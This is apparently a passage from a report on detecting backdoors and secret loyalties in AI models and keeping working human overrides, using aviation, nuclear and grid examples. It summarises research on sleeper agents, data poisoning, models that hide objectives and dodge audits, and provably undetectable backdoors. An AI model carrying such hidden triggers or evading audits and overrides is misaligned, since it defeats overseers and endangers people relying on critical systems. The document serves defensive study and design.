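If *p* is 1 per cent, a clean result from a test that finds nine backdoors in ten lowers the probability of a backdoor to 0.1 per cent. A clean result from a test that finds one in ten lowers it only to 0.9 per cent, and the million guesses above leave it practically unchanged. When the trigger is unknown, testers usually don't know *d*, so they can't tell how much a clean result should reassure them.

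A tester might sometimes set off a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. In the backdoored models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined, words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour. But attackers can make a backdoor more precise. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned generally ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger.

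A trigger can also be something ordinary. In the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against hostile prompts could teach a model to hide it better. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such a trigger looks entirely harmless and that the model passes standard safety evaluations. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment was evidence that safety training can fail to remove one, not that backdoors are common. Specialised training has since been better at removing backdoors from test models, even when the trigger is unknown.

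Testers may even see the harmful output and not recognise it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional coding model that plants security flaws rarely enough to stay within the normal error rate.

### Searching for a secret loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty is harder to catch than one that reacts to a fixed phrase, because a tester has to guess both whom it serves and when. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty, using versions of the openly available model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help a certain politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it, and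 in at most 1 per cent of those where a different politician stood to benefit.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only conversation. They tried five techniques, such as asking about the loyalty directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it, and made 30 attempts with each. An auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties never found this one, and neither did an auditor who also knew what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for the three main models was 17 per cent, and several techniques still failed every time.

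The audits also produced false alarms. When an automated auditing agent knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest trained model gave answers that looked loyal in 40 per cent of audits. The untouched original did so in 70 per cent, so an auditor comparing the two would have accused the wrong model.

Auditors could instead list the plausible politicians and conditions and test every pair. With 200 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, this would take 400,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search too expensive, though a defence ministry might not. The greater difficulty is that the list has to include both the right politician and the right condition.

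Checking the training data was more successful. An AI monitor rated 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of concern. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that got the worst rating were poisoned. When 3.125 per cent was poisoned, one of three was. These are tiny samples, and even 3 per cent is a large share. At the 0.00016 per cent used in the earlier poisoning study, only about one in 6,000 random samples of 100 documents would include a poisoned one, so a monitor would have to read nearly all the data.

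The loyalty in this experiment was crude compared with the flexible kind that Davidson and colleagues fear. Installing it took about 60,000 training conversations, while training a model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 900. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the ability to scheme on someone's behalf but may soon acquire it. Nobody can yet measure how well audits would catch a model with that ability.

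### Looking inside the model

Auditors do much better when they can examine a model's weights and training data as well as converse with it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then searched the model for anything worrying. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using methods that included studying the model's internal activity and searching the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams had genuine training data, which a dishonest developer would be unlikely to hand over.

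Some methods monitor the model's internal activity while it works. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained simple detectors called probes on sleeper-agent models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes could detect when a model was about to misbehave. Given one dangerous case and one safe case, they would rank the dangerous one higher more than 99 per cent of the time, and some were trained on general examples without the trigger. An operator could use a probe to block an action at the last moment, but would not learn of the backdoor until someone used it. Lamerton and Roger add that nobody knows whether probes would work on models that an attacker had trained to evade them.

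A scanner that Microsoft published in 2026 looks for the trigger before anyone uses the model. Models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and the scanner extracts these examples to search for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had at most 14 billion weights, so the result is little evidence of how well the scanner would work on the largest models.

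Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13. If the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent and 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 15 per cent of flagged models would have one, so a buyer would need further evidence before accusing a supplier.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their own method needs the suspect model's weights and a second model that they assume is clean. They train the second model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns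 the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models then differ most on prompts close to the trigger, which gives the auditor a clue to what it is.

The researchers tested the method by ranking 518 groups of prompts from most to least suspicious, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive love of Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed marker, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, probably because a meaningless marker has few related topics that could reveal it. The researchers deliberately included some groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts, but an auditor facing an unknown backdoor cannot check whether her collection does.

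Locating a backdoor inside a model does not necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers knew the trigger and could use the models' internal features to distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch, and the researchers stopped it by suppressing other features.

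### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Researchers built all these test backdoors by ordinary training, but a more careful attacker could in principle build one that is harder to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested sum.

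A backdoor is "undetectable" here if any test that runs in a reasonable time is almost exactly as likely to raise an alarm on a clean model as on a backdoored one. Both an alarm and a clean result from such a test therefore give almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

The theorem has two main parts. One applies to any model, provided testers can only submit inputs and see outputs. It uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and, if so, gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

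The other part holds even if an inspector has the weights and all the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for certain simple kinds of model. Training these models begins with random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed procedure and data and tampers only with those numbers, choosing them so that they still look random to anyone without the key.

Both parts assume that the attacker controls the training or can alter the finished model, that the tester has limited computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Much of the internet's security relies on the same type of mathematical assumption, so this last one is unlikely to be a weak point.

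The theorem describes what a skilled attacker could do. Many real backdoors would be cruder, and the scanner and probes catch crude ones. The theorem's stronger part also does not cover large language models, although Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that other researchers have since written a cryptographic backdoor directly into the weights of a language model. Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to weights as a lesser threat because they are fairly easy to detect, but their examples are random damage and deleted weights, which make the whole model worse in a way that a carefully built backdoor need not.

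Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison the training data, by choosing the labels on its examples, cannot get this cryptographic protection. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training, and so learn any trigger rule the attacker could teach the model. A rule too hard for any defender to learn therefore cannot have been put into the model this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was simple and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

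A defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor to use this result, and usually has none before an attack. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have some of the attacker's inputs and want to know which others would set off the backdoor.

### Proof of origin

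Engineers can also check a model's history without understanding its weights. They compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the running model's hash with that of the approved model, signing each saved version, and requiring several people to approve a new version before anyone uses it. Comparing hashes will almost certainly catch a swapped model, whatever its trigger is. Engineers need a trusted reference copy and access to the computer that runs the model. They must make and test a new reference copy whenever they compress or update the model.

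The training itself is much harder to verify because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. A developer could record the data, random numbers and weights at each step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take an impractical amount of storage. Training runs are also hard to repeat exactly, so an auditor who reran one and got a different model could not easily tell whether someone had cheated.

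Even a perfect record of how a model was built shows only what the developer did. If the model learned from a poisoned web page, the record will list that page as a source without showing that it was poisoned. A dishonest developer can also sign a backdoored model. Volkswagen used its own software to cheat on emissions tests, so a valid signature would have confirmed only that the software came from the company.

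Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a stronger kind of proof, in which the trainer shows mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure with honestly chosen random numbers. This works when the customer decides on the procedure and the data and only rents the computers. A customer who also relies on the trainer's expertise gets proof only that the trainer followed its own plan, which may have been dishonest. Armed forces and grid companies that buy a finished language model are in this weaker position. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override a company's security controls and may influence its internal reviews, so the company's own records are least reliable when its leaders did the tampering.

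### Models from separate suppliers

A buyer who cannot verify a developer's honesty can buy models from several developers and have them check one another's work, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. If one company's chief executive has planted a secret loyalty in its model, a rival's model is unlikely to share it. The buyer does not need access to any developer's weights or records.

However, the suppliers may be less separate than they look. Developers all train on the public web, so the same 250 documents could end up in two companies' training data and lead to a common-cause failure. Two contractors may also sell products built on the same model. Help Net Security reports that the defence company Anduril works with OpenAI and its peer Palantir works with Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models. A buyer therefore has to ask which model each product uses.

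Models that haven't been tampered with also disagree often, so disagreement is poor evidence of tampering. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, even a single model asked the same question about escalation five times frequently gave different answers. Suppose two grid models consider 10,000 switching actions a year and disagree on 2 per cent of them. One malicious action would be among about 200 disagreements, and nobody would have a particular reason to suspect it.

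Comparing two models' decisions can prevent harm even if nobody discovers the backdoor. If a grid breaker opens only when both models agree, a backdoor in one model cannot open it alone. This works where waiting is safe. When a missile is approaching or the grid's frequency is collapsing, an attacker could do just as much damage by making one model refuse to act.

### Who gets enough access to check

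The four defences require very different access, and the people who depend on a model often have the least.

| Defence | Access it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Permission to send the model many prompts | Triggers that the testers did not think of |
| Examining internals | The weights, and often a clean model or the training data for comparison | Backdoors unlike those the method was built for, and cryptographic ones |
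| Verifying origin and changes | The running system, a trusted reference copy and the developer's records | Anything already in the approved version, including what a dishonest developer put there |
| Comparing suppliers | Use of two or more independently built models | Poisoned data that reached every supplier, and tampering that looks like ordinary disagreement |

An army's contracts can require access to a model's weights and records. A foreign government checking whether that army's weapons will comply with a treaty has no such contract, and nobody can measure from outside whether a model will carry out a launch order it is supposed to refuse. Help Net Security contrasts this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25. The two missiles had an identical first stage, but inspectors could tell them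 apart by measuring neutrons.

The article proposes that states agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share, with protections for their secrets. They would begin by monitoring how much computing power each uses for military AI. Computing power can be measured, but it shows how much training a state has done, not what the model learned. A state that shared its weights would also help an adversary search them for weaknesses. Even after examining a model thoroughly, inspectors would need access to the weapon to check that it runs the same model.

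## How can people keep a working override?

If neither testing nor investigation can quickly show whether a system is broken, compromised or misused, the people around it need an override that works in all three cases. An override is a human action that stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing. Many systems have a switch for this, but it may not prevent deaths.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

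On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases an automatic function called MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. MCAS read the angle at which the wings met the air. If the angle was too steep, a motor tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees higher.

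The pilots of the first aircraft did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had concealed it from them, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff. An alert meant to warn crews of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet. The assumption in federal guidelines was that pilots would respond to such a fault within 4 seconds (3 seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

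The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why the real crews had an even harder task than the test pilot. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other effects of a false sensor reading. In the real cockpits, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds after they released the switches. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in about six minutes.

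A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft a day earlier and landed safely. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the tail motor. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

After the Lion Air crash, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, told pilots to use these switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew apparently used them, but MCAS had already tilted the tail, and the switches also disabled the electric motor the pilots needed to tilt it back. They could still move the tail by turning a wheel by hand, but this is very hard at high speed. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

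Indonesian investigators found nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the design and weaknesses in the crew's performance that had already appeared in training. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, one investigator said the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent. That is a fair reason not to blame Boeing alone, but it is a poor defence of the override, because some crews will always perform below average and a safeguard that needs a good crew will sometimes fail.

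### Limits on what the system can do

An operator has little need to react quickly if the system cannot do much harm before she notices. Boeing's corrected version of MCAS works this way. It activates only once and moves the tail so little that pilots can counter it by pulling back on the control column, according to AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX*. Sassofia (2020), a training company, describes additional monitors that detect and stop false tail commands from the flight computers, so safety after that type of failure no longer depends on how fast the pilot reacts.

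A limit on each action is not enough if the system can repeat the action. The original MCAS had a limit on each push but none on the total. Similarly, a grid company that lets an automated controller disconnect at most 2 per cent of customers at a time could still have half its customers cut off after 25 commands. It also needs to limit how many customers the controller can disconnect in an hour or a day.

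The limit should be outside the system it restrains. If the 2 per cent is a number in the controller's own software, then a bad update, an intruder or a dishonest manager can change it. A separate device that refuses further disconnections is harder to defeat, especially if somebody has to visit the substation to adjust it. The best limits are physical, such as a pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose whatever command it receives.

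An override also has to last, but the original MCAS resumed after 5 seconds. According to an FAA text published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the corrected version compares both sensors, and if they differ too much, it stays off for the rest of the flight and alerts the pilots. On a grid, a system that an operator has overruled should not make that decision again until a person allows it to.

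### A way to carry on without it

The Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS but could not undo what it had done. Designers therefore have to ask what condition the equipment will be in after the system stops, and whether people can still correct it. Ideally, the equipment reaches a safe state by itself when power or communication fails, as when a reactor's control rods drop into the core under their own weight.

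Where there is no safe state, people need another way to keep the service running. For a grid, this fallback could be an older automatic scheme with fixed rules, or crews who switch lines by hand. It has to share as little as possible with the system it replaces. The failed restarts in Chile showed that a planned fallback may not work when needed. The surest test is to run the service on the fallback regularly, with real customers, when demand is low.

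The stop command also needs a route that bypasses the system's software. A button that sends a request to that software is only as dependable as the software itself, and a compromised or misaligned system might not carry out the request. A switch that cuts the connection between the system and the breakers works without any response from the system.

### Independent information and enough time

One false sensor reading set off MCAS and most of the alarms that confused the pilots. The Lion Air first officer turned to air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. Radar can measure speed from the ground, but the altitude on a radar screen normally comes from the aircraft's own instruments, so only the speed was independent of them.

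Operators can check any display by tracing each reading back to its sensor. A grid operator who sees a falling frequency on the controller's screen and on a wall panel has only one source if both get their data from the same computer. A cheap meter plugged into a wall outlet would be a second source. For a target list, an independent source might be a recent photograph from outside the database that generated the list.

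The operator then needs time to use the information. An override works only if

time available > time to notice + time to judge + time to act.

Suppose an automated grid controller displays a warning that it will open a breaker in 30 seconds unless someone objects. If an operator needs 10 seconds to notice the message, 60 to telephone the substation and 5 to press a button, she needs 75 seconds, and the breaker will open before she can stop it. Designers should measure these times with ordinary staff, at night, with other alarms sounding, and plan for the slow responses instead of the average. The NTSB's chairman said that the crews in the 737 MAX accidents did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

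If people have too little time to override the system, designers can add a delay before any irreversible action. Where a delay would be dangerous, only limits set in advance can help.

### Who may stop and who may start

A person with the right to stop something may not use it if her employer wants to continue. The FAA lets certain Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, and in 2016 one of them questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activation and false sensor data. He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing made no adequate change. The House committee found that 39 per cent of the employees in this role who responded to a company survey that year reported "undue pressure".

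Where stopping an action is safe, many people should be able to stop it, including some who do not answer to the person in charge. If five people judge independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a harmful command, the chance that at least one notices it is 97 per cent. Starting a dangerous action should require several people to agree, so that one person's mistake or bad intention is not enough to start it. For example, the national control room and the region's own operators might both have to approve a command to disconnect a whole region.

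The rule also has to cover changes to the system, including its settings, its updates, the data it relies on and the list of people who can give approval. Otherwise, an official who needs a colleague's consent to cut off a region could get around the rule by changing one of these alone.

### Records and rehearsals

The records people made around the Lion Air crash were repeatedly incomplete or wrong. The captain's entry didn't mention the switches, and a mechanic's photographs, supposedly of the repaired sensor on the accident aircraft, showed a different aircraft. Investigators could still reconstruct the flights because each aircraft carried a recorder that automatically stored hundreds of measurements and that neither crew nor airline could edit.

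An automated system that holds authority needs a log that no one can secretly rewrite. Its operator can store each log entry with a hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later hash. A dishonest manager with full access could do that, so an outside body, such as a regulator or court, should regularly receive the latest hash. The body can then prove later that someone rewrote the log, even if it never sees the secret contents. It still needs the power to demand those contents, because a hash cannot restore a deleted log.

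Staff also have to practise taking over. A rehearsal that reproduces only the main fault, as Boeing's simulator tests did, leaves out the misleading alarms that staff would face in a real failure. A grid company should include those alarms, choose a time the staff do not expect, and actually disconnect the automated system. Even then, twelve successful monthly rehearsals in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22 per cent. Rehearsals are useful mainly because they expose faults and preserve skill.

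### What a second safeguard is worth

Engineers who add a second safeguard often estimate the chance that both will fail by multiplying their individual failure rates. If each fails 1 time in 100, and they fail independently, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a flood, a bad update or a false sensor reading. The shared cause then disables both 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01). The remaining failures, 9 in 1,000 for each safeguard, coincide by chance only about 8 times in 100,000 (0.009²). In total, both safeguards fail together roughly 1 time in 900, about eleven times as often as simply multiplying their failure rates would give.

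| Safeguards | Each fails | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | About 1 in 9,900 |

A third safeguard with the same weakness adds almost nothing, while making the original two less alike improves the result more than fivefold. This is discouraging for plans to have one AI model supervise another, since models from different companies may share training data. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much two language models' failures overlap, so an engineer who multiplies their error rates is guessing that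 they fail independently. A mechanical limit or a person with her own instruments is likely to share far fewer of a model's failures.

The number of safeguards needed also depends on whether the system can safely stop. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system can't tell which. That is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it. A function that must keep running needs at least three sensors, so that it can ignore a faulty one when the other two agree.

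### Weapons that must always work and never go off

This problem is especially hard for nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Engineers call this the always/never requirement. The two halves conflict because each lock added to prevent an unauthorised detonation can also block an authorised one.

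Suppose a firing system has separate channels, each of which wrongly permits firing 1 time in 100 and wrongly blocks it 1 time in 100. If the channels are independent, the designer can choose between these rules:

| Rule for firing | Fires when it should not | Fails to fire when it should |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two must agree | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
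| Either of two is enough | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two of three must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |

Voting among three channels reduces both kinds of error, which is why aircraft and reactors use it too. But if 10 per cent of the errors have a cause shared across channels, the error rate after voting rises from 1 in 3,400 to about 1 in 800.

Early American nuclear weapons had a crude but effective safeguard in which crews kept the core apart from the bomb, in a hardened vault with mechanical locks that prevented anyone from entering alone, as computer.rip's *nuclear safety* (2023) explains. Newer weapons had the core sealed inside and were often on high alert, so the vault no longer protected them. A 1961 report from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of their engineering, considered malfunctions, human accidents and deliberate unauthorised use. It said malfunctions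 were "never assumed to be negligible", according to the National Security Archive.

The laboratories had good reason to worry. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Designers had relied on sensors that armed a bomb only after detecting the conditions of a real flight, but those conditions are much the same whether a crew releases the bomb or it falls from a disintegrating aircraft. One bomb's parachute opened as it would have in an attack. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

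Later designs separate the two requirements better. A "strong link" keeps the firing circuit open until it receives a unique pattern of signals that stray electricity is very unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a part that the weapon needs in order to fire. It fails early in a fire or crash, before the strong link can give way, so an accident tends to disable the weapon.

#### Two people and a code

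None of this stops a person who fires the weapon on purpose. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes technical devices and procedures that guard against such misuse. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and each of the two must know enough to recognise a wrong action by the other. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys together. A launch normally needs a second bunker to do the same, and while only one has voted, another bunker in the squadron can cancel the launch, so cancelling takes fewer people than launching.

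Coded locks, or permissive action links, go further by preventing the weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the crew receives only with the order. Two officers who conspire, or a terrorist who steals the weapon, still lack the code. In later versions, the code unlocks information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so bypassing the lock does not help. Some weapons also disable themselves if anyone tampers with them.

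People who cared more about "always" sometimes resisted these devices. The President and the Bomb, a research website, lists military resistance among the subjects of a Sandia documentary on the always/never problem. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the launch code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. Such a code would have satisfied inspectors without restraining the crews. The Air Force has denied ever using one.

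These safeguards also don't stop a bad order from the president. The requirement refers to weapons that he has authorised, and no one else has to agree with him. The officers check that the order is genuine, not that it is wise or lawful. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) explains that an American military instruction uses a measure of the probability that crews receive a valid order and carry it out. By that measure, an officer who hesitates over a valid order makes the system less reliable, even if her doubts are sound.

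### Perimeter

In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in case an enemy's first strike killed everyone who could order retaliation. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, and Perimeter went on duty in 1985.

Soviet leaders could switch on Perimeter in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and shaking of the ground, and checked whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

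American coded locks keep weapons locked unless the president sends a signal to release them, but under the Soviet Perimeter system, silence from the leadership helped to release them. Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's designers, argued that this seemingly reckless system made war less likely. A leader who doubted a warning, as Petrov did in 1983, could switch Perimeter on and wait instead of launching on a possible false alarm, because retaliation would still follow if the warning turned out to be true.

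Yarynich's argument is sound about false alarms, but the system's conditions were less independent than they look. A single nuclear accident near Moscow during a crisis could have produced both the explosion and the loss of communications. The officers in the bunker would then have had minutes to decide, with little information except what Perimeter gave them. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know it existed.

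### A water plant, step by step

Most automated systems are far less dangerous than a missile force, and the same principles are easier to apply to them. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology with seven partner agencies. The example below applies that guidance to a water plant whose managers want an AI model to set the dose of chlorine, which kills germs but is harmful in excess. The plant, its equipment and the numbers are invented.

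1. The managers ask whether they need AI at all. The agencies advise operators to consider established technology first. An ordinary controller that adds chlorine in proportion to the flow may be good enough. If the managers still want AI, they write down what it has to achieve and how rare its false alarms must be.
2. They choose a small predictive model trained on the plant's own measurements. Given the agencies' warning about language models, they use one only to write reports in the office.
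3. They negotiate with the supplier. The contract should say which AI components the product contains, let the plant disable them, and oblige the supplier to report signs that the model gives bad advice. The managers also ask whether it can run without a constant internet connection.
4. They send data out of the plant's control network to the model, without giving the model a permanent way back in. An operator reads the recommended dose and enters it herself. An intruder who takes over the model can then mislead her but cannot reach the pumps.
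5. They test the model away from the live plant, then with real control hardware that is not connected to the water supply. Only after that do they try it in production.
6. They train operators to check the model against other evidence. The agencies mention alternative sensors and even the human senses. Here, an operator could test a sample of water by hand every few hours.
7. They set thresholds at which the plant returns to its old controller, for example when the recommended dose differs from the hand test by more than a fixed amount. They add the loss of the AI model to their emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace it.
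8. They log the model's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that an investigator can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine. They also keep operators practised in dosing by hand, since the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode that skill.

If the managers later let the model set the dose directly, step 4 no longer protects them. The agencies advise operators to limit such active control without a human in the loop, and to use safety thresholds or other sensors to create points where a person can intervene. With the model in direct control, the plant would depend much more on physical limits. Suppose the normal dose is 2 milligrams per litre and the pump can deliver at most 4 at full water flow. If the flow drops to a quarter, the same pump can deliver up to 16, so the plant needs a simple circuit, separate from the model, that slows or stops the pump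 when the flow falls.

Stopping the pump is also dangerous, because untreated water can carry disease. In its safe state, the plant therefore closes the outlet and supplies the town from a tank of treated water. A tank that lasts 12 hours gives the staff that long to find the fault.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves the numbers to the operator. Its more serious gap is that it barely covers managers who give harmful instructions. The agencies wrote it for operators who want to protect their own plants, so it deals mostly with intruders and faulty models. A plant that followed all eight steps would still need to require a second person's consent and keep a copy of the log outside the manager's reach.

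### When override does harm

Whoever holds an override can also abuse it. The official who wants to black out a region might "override" a controller that is correctly keeping the lights on. The attackers at the Saudi refinery targeted the safety controllers themselves. Giving many people a stop button increases this risk. If 20 people can stop a service, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so maliciously, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent a year. There is a separate dispute over whether the supplier of an AI model should have a stop button.

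Designers can limit the harm from a false or malicious stop by letting one person pause the system briefly but requiring several people to prolong the pause. The pause then ends by itself unless others agree to extend it. A stop should also do no more than necessary. For example, an operator who doubts a decision about one district does not need the power to switch off the whole grid.

People also override systems that are right. At Three Mile Island, the operators shut off emergency cooling pumps that had started correctly. If a grid operator catches nine harmful proposals a year but also blocks about 100 sound ones, her vetoes help overall only if a wrong decision does, on average, more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless override (100/9). That is easily true of an order to fire a missile at an airliner, but probably false of routine voltage adjustments. Designers can improve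 the ratio by making it easy to overrule the system in the cautious direction and harder to switch off a protection. This works only when everyone knows which direction is cautious. Training operators to trust the system more may produce the opposite error, accepting wrong decisions, because of automation bias.

Stopping an automated system is sometimes as dangerous as letting it continue. A controller balancing a grid during a storm may be compromised, but switching it off could bring the grid down. The operator has a middle option if she can withdraw authority in stages, first preventing new disconnections, then returning one region at a time to the older automatic scheme and checking the frequency on a separate meter after each step. This requires the older scheme to be running and tested, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Companies often install automation to save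 that money, and once they have dismissed the crews and scrapped the old equipment, the off switch may remain with no other system to take over.

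## What do governments now require, and who may switch the system off?

Governments have begun to require human involvement in some automated decisions. Their rules deal mostly with machines that fail and outsiders who break in, and much less with ministers or commanders who misuse a working system. These officials often belong to the authority that writes and interprets the rules and grants exceptions. A rule can restrain them only if it prevents them from acting alone or exposes their actions to someone who does not answer to them.

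### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. When a ship's crew switches on Phalanx because missiles are approaching, their judgment of the situation can satisfy the directive, even though an algorithm then picks the targets.

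The word "appropriate" lets armed forces vary human involvement with the situation, which is useful because a ship's last defence and a drone hunting people in a town need very different amounts of it. But the word also makes the standard hard to enforce. After a bad strike, a commander can claim that his level of judgement was appropriate, and an investigator has no fixed minimum to compare it with.

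Other parts of the directive are more exact. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. Its display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system will perform. In 2003, such a display might have warned the Patriot officer whose order to ready the launchers led the system to fire. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires fresh approval.

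Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack don't need this senior review if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

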